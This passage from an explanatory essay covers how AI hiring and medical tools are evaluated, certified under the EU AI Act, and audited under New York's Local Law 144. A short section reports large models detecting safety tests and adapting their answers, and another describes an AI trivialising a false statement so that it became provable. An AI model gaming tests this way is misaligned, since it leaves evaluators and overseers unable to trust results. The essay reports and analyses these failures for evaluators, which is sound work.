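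The alerts may also have affected the results. Wong and colleagues identified sepsis partly by whether doctors had ordered antibiotics and cultures. An alert might prompt those orders, and the model's prediction could then be counted as correct because doctors had acted on it. Sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the hospitals introduced the new version, so the effect was probably small.

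Whether a model passes a test can depend on the choice of measure, even when the model and patients are the same. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports an AUC of 0.86 when each hospital stay counts once and 0.62 when every score during the stay counts. With the second method, there were about 24 false alerts for every true one. The lower figure better reflects the experience of nurses who answer the alerts, though a brochure would naturally quote the higher one.

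Wong and colleagues advise hospitals to test the model on their own patients. The same advice applies to the CV tool, since a hospital that recruits mainly from local nursing colleges may have applicants who differ greatly from those in the maker's test.

### Why fairness measures conflict

Wong and colleagues also compared the sepsis model's performance by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found that performance closely followed the base rate, or how common sepsis was in each group. When base rates differ between groups, a system that makes mistakes can't satisfy all the usual fairness measures at once.

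Suppose 1,000 older and 1,000 younger nurses apply for jobs, and 500 of the older nurses and 200 of the younger ones are suitable. The numbers are invented, but the conflict would arise whenever the proportion of suitable applicants differed between the two groups. The table shows three possible versions of the CV tool.

| Version | Applicants | Shortlisted | Shortlisted nurses who are suitable | Suitable nurses rejected | Unsuitable nurses shortlisted |
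|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Older | 500 | 400 (80%) | 100 of 500 (20%) | 100 of 500 (20%) |
| A | Younger | 200 | 160 (80%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |
| B | Older | 500 | 400 (80%) | 100 of 500 (20%) | 100 of 500 (20%) |
| B | Younger | 320 | 160 (50%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 160 of 800 (20%) |
| C | Older | 125 | 100 (80%) | 400 of 500 (80%) | 25 of 500 (5%) |
| C | Younger | 200 | 160 (80%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |

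Version A rejects the same share of suitable nurses in both groups, and its shortlists are equally reliable for both. But an unsuitable older nurse is four times as likely to get an interview as an unsuitable younger one. Version B removes that difference, but only half of the younger nurses it shortlists are suitable, so the manager may start to distrust younger candidates. Version C makes the shortlists equally reliable and gives unsuitable nurses in both groups the same chance of an interview, but it rejects 80% of the suitable older nurses.

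Better engineering can reduce the errors but can't remove the conflict. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains it with a result that Chouldechova published in 2017, which holds for any system that sorts people into two classes:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

p is the base rate, PPV is the share of selected people who are suitable, FNR is the share of suitable people the system rejects, and FPR is the share of unsuitable people it selects. In version A, FPR is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% for older nurses and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5% for younger ones. If PPV and FNR are the same for both groups but p is not, FPR has to differ. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) derives this conflict from Bayes' rule in a few lines. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) points out that it can be avoided only if base rates are equal or predictions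 are perfect.

The best-known argument of this kind was over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported that the tool wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. Its maker, then called Northpointe, replied that the tool was calibrated, meaning that a given score indicated the same risk in both groups. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) reports that the maker showed this. The two sides used different measures, so both could be right about the numbers and still disagree about whether the tool was fair.

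*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) offers a partial solution, in which scores are calibrated for each group and decisions based on them have equal error rates. This helps if people use the scores as well as the decisions. But the shortlists would still differ in how many suitable nurses they contained, as in version B.

Someone therefore has to choose which measure of fairness to apply. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* bases the choice on how the system is used: missed cases may matter most for a screening test that leads to a second look, while the number of people wrongly flagged matters more for detention. Other sources reject some measures altogether. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), for example, argues against using equal false-positive rates as a measure of fairness.

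For a hiring tool, the share of suitable applicants it rejects seems the most important measure, because those applicants lose a job they should have had. It is also the hardest to determine, because the hospital never sees those applicants at work. The impact ratio, which is 0.4 for younger nurses in version A, is much easier to calculate because it needs only the selection rates. But selection rates alone can't show whether the tool chose well.

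A certifier can truthfully report each of these figures. If the certificate just says "fair", the manager can't tell whether the tool is version A, B or C.

### Properties that can be proved

Engineers can state some properties exactly and prove them without sampling. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's AI model Claude wrote such proofs for 123 open-source software libraries. Such work used to take experts years. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that this project took a few weeks.

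The proofs cover 239 small test programs that feed data into the libraries. For any input under 64 megabytes, each program will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. A proof covers every such input, which even a very long run of tests does not. Separate software checks each step of the proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it.

But the guarantee applies to a mathematical model of the computer and to the stated property, and the libraries may still have other bugs. In kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers*, a researcher fed random data to a formally verified version of zlib, a widely used compression program, and found a memory error in the software that runs underneath it. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) quotes an account of what appears to be the same test, in which 105 million runs found no memory errors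 in the verified code, and both of the bugs that turned up were outside what the proofs covered.

A proof can also be valid but useless. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes an AI that had to translate a deliberately false algebraic statement into formal language: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct value is 45). The AI defined x as a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable.

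A certifier who receives a proof should therefore spend most of the time checking its assumptions and exactly what it claims to prove. This can take much less work than checking the proof by hand. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI to prove security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. Software checks the proofs, which run to about 6.5 million lines, but they rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust.

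The company might prove that no CV can crash the CV tool, or that the tool's score never depends on the name field. The second proof would be useful, but the tool could still guess an applicant's sex from other details, such as a women's hockey team. Nobody can prove that the tool finds good nurses, because a good nurse can't be defined exactly.

### Systems that can tell they are being tested

A test is useful only if the system behaves the same way in use. That is a safe assumption for the emotion recogniser, a small network that does the same calculation in a laboratory as in a gallery, but less safe for large general-purpose models. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), a model that detects a test may give the answers evaluators expect, which makes good results weaker evidence about daily use. The UK's AI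 Security Institute, which tests models before release, also warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

This affects hiring if the CV tool is built on such a model. A common way to test for bias is to submit pairs of CVs that are identical except for the name. Hundreds of these pairs in a row don't resemble a normal day's applications, so a model might treat them more carefully than real ones. Testers can reduce the problem by using realistic CVs and mixing them in with ordinary work. They can also compare the test results with a sample of the tool's everyday decisions, which requires access to the hospital's records.

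## Does a certificate still hold when the system changes?

A certificate describes a system as it was when it was assessed. Hiring software may change every few weeks because its maker fixes errors, retrains it on newer CVs or replaces the underlying language model. Some customers also alter their own copies. The AI Act therefore has to distinguish changes that make the old assessment out of date from ordinary maintenance.

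### What counts as a substantial modification

The Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change after sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial assessment. The change must either affect the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk AI or modify its intended purpose. The duty applies even if the system stays with its current user.

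Updates range from correcting a spelling mistake on the results page, which does not affect compliance, to changing how the tool treats career breaks, which probably does. Many fall in between. The European Commission's *Recital 128* refers to any change that "may" affect compliance, and gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples. Read literally, that covers many updates, because a company often can't tell whether an update has affected accuracy until it tests the new version.

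*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) draws on the Commission's general guide to EU product law. Under that guide, a change is substantial if the maker's original risk assessment did not allow for it and it makes the product dangerous in a new way, or more dangerous, so that people need extra protection. The maker does not have to repeat tests on anything the change did not affect. This probably saves less work for a neural network than for a machine, since retraining can change any of the network's outputs.

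The maker of a face recognition system must tell its notified body about any change that could affect compliance or the intended purpose. According to the European Commission, the notified body then decides whether the change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. Under internal control, the company that makes the CV tool decides alone, and it has an incentive to call a change minor. The incentive is stronger for a tool sold before December 2027, because a significant design change would bring it under the high-risk rules for the first time.

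### One hiring tool, three changes

Suppose the software company built its CV tool on another company's language model, assessed the tool for ranking nurses, and sold it to the hospital in 2028.

The model supplier then releases a new version, and the software company switches to it. Schnurr considers a similar swap that significantly affects the tool's accuracy, and finds that the need for a new assessment depends on what the initial one anticipated. The company needs a new assessment if it had not planned for the swap and the swap affects compliance, for example because the tool now rejects more older nurses.

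The software company would know about a swap it made itself. If the supplier replaced the model without warning, the company might notice only that the scores had changed. In either case, the hospital would probably notice nothing. The Act requires the supplier and the software company to agree in writing on the information and technical access the software company needs, and the European Union added fines in July 2026 for breaking this duty. The software company would be wise to ask for advance notice of updates in that agreement.

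Next, the hospital fine-tunes its copy by training it further on its own past hiring decisions. If the software company offered this as a feature and assessed its effects, the change was planned. Otherwise, the tool probably needs a new assessment, because the extra training could easily change how it treats different groups.

The hospital would have to do that assessment. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, anyone who makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system becomes its provider. So does anyone who puts their own name on one, although in that case a contract can allocate the duties differently. The software company would no longer be the provider of that copy.

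The software company, as the original provider, might never find out about the change unless the fine-tuning ran on its own servers. Schnurr sees no direct duty on the hospital to tell it. As the new provider, the hospital would have to register the system in the EU database, but it would do so only if it realised it had become the provider. A rejected nurse would have no way of knowing that the system had been changed.

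Finally, the hospital might start using the tool to choose which of its nurses to promote. That would probably require a new assessment, because the Act lists promotion separately from recruitment. In Schnurr's version of this case, a retailer also feeds performance reviews and attendance data into its hiring tool and adds a feature that judges candidates' videos. Those additions could affect compliance too.

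The answer is less clear if the hospital uses the tool to recruit accountants, because hiring nurses and hiring accountants are both recruitment. The intended purpose includes the context and conditions of use that the provider gives in its instructions, technical documentation and sales materials. Accountants could therefore fall within the original purpose if a brochure advertises the tool for ranking "candidates for any role", but would fall outside it if the instructions mention only nurses.

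Even then, the hospital could argue that it has not changed the system and is only using it against the instructions, for which the Act has a separate term, misuse. On this reading no new assessment is due, although nobody has ever assessed the tool for accountants. The personnel manager would know about the new job but might not realise that it mattered.

The Commission is preparing guidelines on these questions. Schnurr wants them to leave routine updates outside the rule, so that companies do not put off improvements to avoid another assessment. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would benefit from a narrow rule, are among the supporters of the series that published the paper. But the argument is good, because making it expensive to correct biased tools would keep them in use.

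### Changes approved in advance

Some systems keep learning after sale. According to the European Commission's text of Article 43(4), changes to such a system do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. Article 3's definition of substantial modification also excludes other changes that the provider planned in its initial assessment.

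For the CV tool, the company might plan to retrain every three months on the same kind of applications. It could promise to release a new version only if the share of suitable nurses it rejects stays within 2 percentage points of the original figure in every age group. If that share is about 20%, the company needs around 1,540 suitable nurses in each age group to measure it to within 2 points. A plan to "maintain performance" would require much less testing, but it would allow almost any change.

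American regulators have a more developed version of this idea, the predetermined change control plan. Congress gave it a legal basis in December 2022, and the FDA published its final guidance for AI devices two years later. The maker submits the plan with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the maker will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan. For instance, the maker of a stroke detector could retrain it for a new brand of scanner if the new version still found a stated share of strokes in a fixed set of test scans.

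The FDA reviews the plan before it takes effect and can refuse it. A European notified body would also see a face recognition company's plan when it examined the technical documentation. But the company that makes the CV tool writes and approves its own plan.

Advance planning also has limits, even with outside review. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, calls it practically untenable to anticipate and analyse every permissible change, especially in systems based on generative AI. A company can plan to retrain its tool on next year's CVs, but it can't say much about a language model that its supplier hasn't built yet.

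A planned change to one system can also make another perform worse. Schnurr gives the example of a hospital that uses one AI system to estimate each patient's risk from an operation, and a second to raise the alarm if a patient deteriorates afterwards. The second system sets its alarm thresholds partly from the first one's risk score. A planned update then makes the risk score more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm system may now perform worse, because its maker validated it with the old scores. Neither system has undergone a substantial modification, and the hospital may be the only party that knows they are connected.

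### When is a changed system still the same system?

The Act treats a substantially modified system as a new one, so applying this rule requires a criterion for when a system remains the same over time. Ferrario develops one by adapting a philosophical account of human-made objects.

On this account, an AI system's function is what its makers designed it to do. Its trustworthiness profile is the set of requirements it must meet to count as working properly, such as accuracy and fairness, and its trustworthiness level is how well it meets them overall at a given time. A system remains the same system if and only if its function, profile and level all stay the same, so new code does not make it a new system unless one of these changes.

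Ferrario applies this to software that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. During an outbreak of respiratory disease, the provider retrains it nightly for about a month, adds fairness constraints and changes how it explains its decisions. The hospital's engineers also change it. Accuracy stays stable, so the provider insists that the system is the same, but many clinicians disagree. The new constraints and explanations alter the profile, so Ferrario sides with the clinicians unless the provider had set out these changes in advance.

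In Ferrario's view, the Act's test already covers the function and the profile but has no overall measure of the level. Ferrario proposes combining accuracy, safety, fairness and other measures into a score with a few bands, much as car safety ratings do. A fall into a lower band would prompt a new assessment, but small changes within a band would not.

This would help with gradual change, as long as each new version is compared with the one the provider assessed. Suppose each of ten updates raises the share of suitable older nurses that the CV tool rejects by one percentage point. No single update looks serious, but together they raise the share from 20% to 30%. Schnurr suggests checking periodically whether small updates have added up to a substantial modification, but notes that this would add to companies' costs.

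The combined score is harder to defend, because a tool could become more accurate overall but less fair to older nurses and still stay in the same band. Ferrario replies that judging each measure separately would set off too many alarms. Ferrario would also require providers to disclose and justify their weightings. But the Act's requirements apply separately, so a provider can't make up for poor human oversight with high accuracy. Separate limits, each with some room for random variation, would fit the law better.

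Ferrario also points out that the Act has no test for whether two stand-alone systems on sale at the same time count as one system. Fine-tuning could leave a hundred hospitals with a hundred different CV-screening tools under one name. If one of them discriminated against older nurses, the authorities would have to decide whether that was evidence against the other 99.

### Expiry dates, monitoring and incident reports

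Under Article 44 of the EU AI Act, a notified body's certificate lasts at most four years for the uses in Annex III and five for AI in products. The notified body can renew it after a reassessment. If the body finds that the system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, unless the provider corrects the problem by a deadline the body sets.

The article sets no such limit for a provider's own declaration. If the company never substantially modified its CV tool, it could still rely on its 2028 assessment in 2038, when nurses' qualifications and CVs might look quite different.

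However, Springlex's *Article 72* (2024) requires every provider of a high-risk system to monitor it after sale, collecting and analysing data on its performance throughout its lifetime to judge whether it still complies. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan, three months before the rules for hiring tools start to apply.

The data may come from deployers or other sources. This is a serious difficulty for a hiring tool, because the software company may see the scores but not who got an interview.

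Providers must also report serious incidents to the authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. According to the law firm Jones Walker (2025), the deadline ranges from two to fifteen days, depending on the incident. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reports as an early warning system that should help authorities spot harmful patterns.

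Incident reporting should work reasonably well for a robot arm, because people notice when it crushes someone's hand. Unlawful discrimination by a hiring tool may also be a serious incident, but people can usually detect it only by comparing many decisions. If neither the hospital nor the software company compares them, they won't find an incident to report.

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* says the reporting duty starts on 2 August 2026. But the duty covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so few if any providers will have had to file a report yet.

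### Is a one-off check enough?

Jacobs and colleagues argue that a single inspection of a learning or opaque system is inconclusive. A learning system can get worse after the inspection, for instance if its own past decisions feed back into its training data and make it steadily more biased. An opaque system may behave unpredictably in untested situations. They conclude that an assessor has to examine how the provider handles changes and surprises, and return later to check whether the provider follows its procedures.

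Annex VII provides for such visits and lets the notified body enter the premises where the provider develops and tests its AI. Annex VI does not provide for visits. After the CV tool's first assessment, the company's own monitoring is therefore the only regular check the procedure guarantees.

The argument for later checks is strongest for systems that learn in use. If the company froze its model after training, the model would not change on its own, although the applicants might. Later checks would still be useful, because a few years of real decisions would include situations that the original test missed.

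The usual objection to reassessing a system after every change is that assessors are already scarce, small companies would struggle most with the fees, and no one could examine every version of a tool that changes monthly.

But instead of examining every version, an auditor could pick a few updates on an annual visit, check that the company tested them as its plan required, and repeat one of the tests. The Commission can extend Annex VII or "parts thereof" to hiring tools, so it could perhaps require these audits while still letting companies do the first assessment themselves.

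## What does a bias audit of a hiring tool show?

New York City requires some employers to get an outside audit of their hiring software every year. Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring tools. If the hospital with the CV tool were in New York, it might have to publish an audit before using the tool to rank nurses. The audit could show the personnel manager how evenly the tool treated men and women, or different racial groups, in one set of data. The hospital's own shortlists could still be far less even, because the hospital picks the cut-off score.

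### Who has to commission an audit

New York City makes employers and employment agencies responsible for the audit, whereas the EU's AI Act makes the provider assess a hiring tool. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) explains that the city can regulate employers on its territory but not software companies based elsewhere.

DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) sets out three duties for employers. They must have an independent auditor examine the tool every year, and post a summary of the latest results on their website. They must also tell applicants in the city that they will use the tool and which qualifications or characteristics it assesses. Applicants can ask for a different process, but according to Wright and colleagues the employer has to agree only if another law requires it, for instance when the applicant has a disability.

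An auditor counts as independent if it has no financial stake in the employer or the audit's outcome, apart from its fee. It usually works from the tool's results, because most employers rent their tools and neither they nor their auditors normally have access to the software company's code or training data.

### How auditors calculate the impact ratio

The auditor calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants that the tool selects, then divides each rate by the highest group's rate to get the impact ratio. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the impact ratio is 1 for men and 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8 for women. The auditor does the same for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Asian women.

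Many tools score each applicant and leave the selection to the employer. For these, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scored above the median, the middle score of everyone in the sample.

American regulators have long used a benchmark called the four-fifths rule. Under federal guidelines, they generally treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring practice has an adverse impact on a group. The rule isn't the legal definition of discrimination, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal workplace civil rights law, has called it "merely a rule of thumb".

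Local Law 144 does not adopt the four-fifths rule or any other pass mark. An employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though it might break others.

The rule also works badly for small groups. Suppose a tool selects half of a large group and gives each of 20 applicants from a small group the same 50% chance. It has a 13% chance of selecting seven or fewer of the 20, which would put the ratio below 0.8 by luck. With 200 applicants in the smaller group, the chance of a ratio below 0.8 is about 1 in 500.

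### One tool with several cut-offs

Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply for nursing jobs, and the CV tool's scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) in both groups. The spread is the same, but the men's average is 0.3 standard deviations lower. If the cut-off is c standard deviations above the women's mean, the impact ratio for men is

(1 − Φ(c + 0.3)) ÷ (1 − Φ(c))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

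| Cut-off, measured from the women's mean | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio for men |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation below | 841 | 758 | 0.90 |
| 0.15 below (the median of all applicants) | 560 | 440 | 0.79 |
| At the mean | 500 | 382 | 0.76 |
| 1.5 above | 67 | 36 | 0.54 |

The same tool would satisfy the four-fifths rule comfortably at a hospital that is short of nurses and interviews most applicants, but fail it badly at a famous hospital that interviews only the top few percent. If scores follow a bell curve and one group's average is slightly lower, the ratio of the groups' selection rates drops as the cutoff rises.

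The low cut-off also does harm. It rejects 242 men and 159 women, so a man is about one and a half times as likely to be rejected, even though a ratio of 0.90 looks mild.

An audit of a scoring tool would show none of this. The auditor uses the median whatever the employer does, so both hospitals could publish a ratio of 0.79, which would slightly overstate the disparity at the first hospital and greatly understate it at the second.

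The median can even hide a difference completely. If men and women had the same average score but the men's scores were 20% less spread out, the audit's ratio would be 1. But at the highest cut-off in the table, the famous hospital would shortlist 67 women and 30 men.

When a tool does the selecting itself, the published ratio reflects a real cut-off, but possibly not the employer's own, because the city's rules let an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool. If an auditor combined the data from the two hospitals above, the tool would have selected 908 of 2,000 women and 794 of 2,000 men. Both hospitals could then post a ratio of 0.87, and applicants to the famous one would have no way of knowing that its own ratio was 0.54.

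Gerchick and colleagues describe an earlier critique by Filippi and colleagues, who proposed measures that take better account of cut-offs and depend less on how the scores are distributed. A simpler fix would be to publish the ratio at several cut-offs, including the one the employer uses. This is feasible, since some audit reports already give results for more than one cut-off.

### What the audit leaves out

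The law requires the audit to check only for bias by sex, race and ethnicity. Discrimination by age, disability and pregnancy is also a long-standing problem in hiring, but the required audit does not cover it. Gerchick and colleagues cite research by Groves and colleagues, who studied the public comments on the city's rules and concluded that industry lobbying had helped to keep these characteristics out.

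According to Wright and colleagues, the first American case about bias in hiring software concerned a system that automatically screened out older applicants. It ended in a 2023 settlement with the EEOC. An auditor who met every requirement of Local Law 144 could have found nothing wrong with that system, because the law doesn't require testing for age bias.

Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Among 5,000 applicants, that could be a group of 99 people. The missing ratios are often those for Native Hawaiians, Pacific Islanders, American Indians and Alaska Natives. Leaving them out avoids publishing figures that are mostly noise, but these applicants then learn nothing about their group from the audit.

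The audit doesn't measure how well the tool chooses nurses. A tool that ranked CVs at random would have impact ratios close to 1 in any large sample. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 sets the right test for any screening device: "does it actually measure what the job requires?"

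That question matters for low ratios too. The hospital may have a good defence if the tool selects fewer men because fewer of them have the intensive-care experience the job needs. Its defence is much weaker if the cause is that the tool scores cover letters higher for using the word "caring". The impact ratio could be 0.76 in both cases. It compares only selection rates, so it can't settle the conflicts between fairness measures that arise when the proportion of suitable applicants differs between groups.

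An auditor could truthfully state that, in a specified set of applications, men scored above the median 0.79 times as often as women. That calculation doesn't support a claim that the tool is free from bias.

### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for audits, because the city keeps no central collection. By early November 2024 they had found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and one kind of job. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, or roughly ten.

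In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, not by sex alone. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a group of non-white applicants had a rate less than four-fifths of the white applicants' rate. The other sets showed no clear pattern.

Wright and colleagues, who studied fewer reports, found that 96% of 386 impact ratios were above 0.8. This is consistent with Gerchick and colleagues' finding, because Wright and colleagues counted individual ratios while Gerchick and colleagues counted audits with any low ratio. The 386 ratios came from 13 reports, or about 30 per report. If 4% of ratios are low and scattered at random, about 70% of reports would contain at least one. An employer could therefore describe its results as "96% above the benchmark", and a critic could call the same results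 a failure.

The ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's selection rate, so it can't be more than 1. But 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1, because their auditors had compared some groups with one that didn't have the highest rate. This often happened because auditors disagreed about which groups were eligible for comparison.

About 75% of the reports used historical data from real applicants. Another 16% used test data, which the law allows when there aren't enough real applicants for a statistically significant audit. Some of this test data was nearly worthless. In some audits, a random-number generator produced the applicants' scores, so they had no connection with the tool and were bound to be fairly equal across groups. In others, the test data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group.

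Audits that used historical data also had problems. Several employers, including JetBlue and Pfizer, posted audits of tools from the software company HireVue that seemed to rest on the same analysis. This may have been lawful, since the rules allow audits to pool data from several employers, but readers usually could not tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer that posted the audit.

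The most common defect was missing data on applicants' race or sex, which many people decline to give on an application form. In 83% of the audits, one or both were missing for some applicants, and in several, those applicants far outnumbered the rest.

To see how much missing group data could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest selection rates each group might have had. Suppose a tool selected s of the a applicants known to belong to a group, and another x applicants did not state their group. If all x belonged to this group, its true selection rate would be between s ÷ (a + x), if the tool selected none of them, and (s + x) ÷ (a + x), if it selected all of them. For example, a tool selects 50 of 100 men, 45 of 100 women and an unknown number of 50 people who did not state their sex. The published ratio for women is 0.9, but if the 50 were all women, the true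 ratio could be between 0.6 and 1.27.

On this assumption, 70% of the ratios could really have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is extreme, because people who skip the question are unlikely to belong to a single group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the figure fell to 28%. The second figure seems the better guide, although people who expect discrimination may be more likely than others to skip the question.

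Some companies made much stronger claims than their data supported. One software company wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but the published version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor awarded passes against various standards, sometimes when most of the applicants' details were missing. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed anyone.

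Some auditors have also criticised the system, saying that these audits are not complete evaluations of a hiring tool. In interviews with Groves and colleagues, auditors said they had difficulty getting the data they needed. They also worried that the law leaves so much open to interpretation that a dishonest company could pick the most flattering data. Auditing firms have since proposed improvements to the rules, though more detailed audits would also bring them more work.

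### Why most employers have published nothing

Wright and colleagues had 155 students search employers' websites for audits and notices, as job seekers might. Of 391 employers, 18 (5%) had posted an audit report and 13 (3%) had posted a notice to applicants. According to Gerchick and colleagues, only 13 of the audit reports were distinct.

These numbers do not show that 95% of employers were breaking the law. An employer without a published audit might not use hiring software, might never have heard of the law, or might have decided that the law did not cover its tool. It might still have been looking for an auditor, since the study took place only about five months after the law took effect. It might have done an audit but kept the result private or posted it somewhere hard to find. Employers may also send the notice by email or post, so a count of notices on websites is bound to miss some.

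Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", meaning that an outsider can confirm that an employer has complied but can't establish that it hasn't.

The main reason is that employers have so much discretion. The law applies only if software substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, it does so if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. If a hospital gives the CV score 40% of the weight, and the interview and references 30% each, the tool needs an audit. If the hospital gives the score 30% and the interview 40%, the tool doesn't need one. The tool has the same biases in both cases, and the hospital describes its own process.

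In the second case the hospital could be honest, or it could have adjusted the percentages on a lawyer's advice, or written them down and then ignored them. A recruiter with 600 applications and one afternoon may rely on the score regardless of the policy. The law gives applicants no formal way to challenge the hospital's decision that it isn't covered.

Employers have a financial reason to use this discretion. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. The law doesn't specify whether a violation means one tool, one job advert or one applicant. A discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and a published ratio of 0.54 might help someone bring one. Wright and colleagues point out that federal regulators offer no protection to employers who publish a bad result to comply with the city's law.

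This could also explain why so many published ratios look good. If employers with poor results are more likely to decide they aren't covered, the published audits overrepresent good results. This explanation is plausible but difficult to test, because testing it would require the unpublished audits.

### What the State Comptroller found

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit (report 2024-N-6) of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the department's enforcement system ineffective.

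The department reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff then reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies posted their results. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, which carries out such audits and stands to gain from stricter enforcement, but DLA Piper gives the same figures.

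A single company could account for several of the 17 potential violations, and nobody has established that all 17 broke the law. Even so, the comparison is good evidence of weak enforcement. All 32 companies had published an audit, so disputes about whether the law covered them can't explain why the department missed so much.

The comparison is little evidence about employers without a published audit. Its 32 names came from lists of companies that had published audits, and so had at least tried to comply. Researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled the lists.

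The department relied mainly on complaints to find the others, and the Comptroller's staff tested how well that worked by calling the city's 311 information line. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the test calls about hiring tools never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. The department also made little use of its own investigation procedures or of the city's technology office, which had agreed to help.

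In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025), then the department's commissioner, told the City Council that the department was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues". The law passed in the final month of Mayor Bill de Blasio's administration, which gave the department no new resources to make up for this lack of expertise. Mayuga favoured educating employers first and said there had been few complaints.

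In its reply to the Comptroller, the department said it had seen no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That is not very reassuring, because we would expect few complaints whether or not employers were obeying the law. A rejected nurse often can't know whether a tool made the decision, whether the law covered it, or whether the hospital should have published something. If the nurse does complain, the call may go to the wrong office.

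The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better reviews of audits, and more use of interviews and demonstrations of the tools. But it cited limited resources and refused to research why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. The promised improvements should therefore help most with employers that have already published an audit.

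### Changes in 2026

Enforcement may now become stricter. In May, Levine (2026) reported in *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine* that the department could employ 561 people, the most in its history, but employed only 409. Levine, who became commissioner at the start of the year, listed actions against delivery apps, fast-food franchises and a used-car dealer, among others, but did not mention Local Law 144. The department may have been working on hiring tools without announcing it.

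By October, Levine's plans for AI emphasised enforcing existing city laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) names algorithmic decision-making among the department's early priorities and describes a new division for research and data analysis. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) also orders research into how such tools affect employees.

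Employers' duties seem unchanged. In August, Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) still described a yearly audit, a published summary and a notice to applicants. More inspectors could make employers publish more audits and correct the worst ones, and could challenge some employers' claims that the law doesn't cover them. But they would not change the measure, so the famous hospital could comply fully and still publish 0.79 when its real ratio was 0.54.

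Local Law 144 also relies on other laws to determine whether a published result is acceptable. Federal law, for example, prohibits some practices that exclude one group more than another, even when nobody intended to discriminate. Burrows writes that the Trump administration is attacking this protection. If federal agencies pursue fewer of these cases, a low impact ratio will have fewer consequences.

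Two states have taken a different approach from New York's audits. In Illinois, using AI in employment decisions has been a civil rights violation since January 2026 if the effect is discriminatory. The rule covers what the employer does with the tool, so a hospital in Chicago would be responsible for the cut-off it sets.

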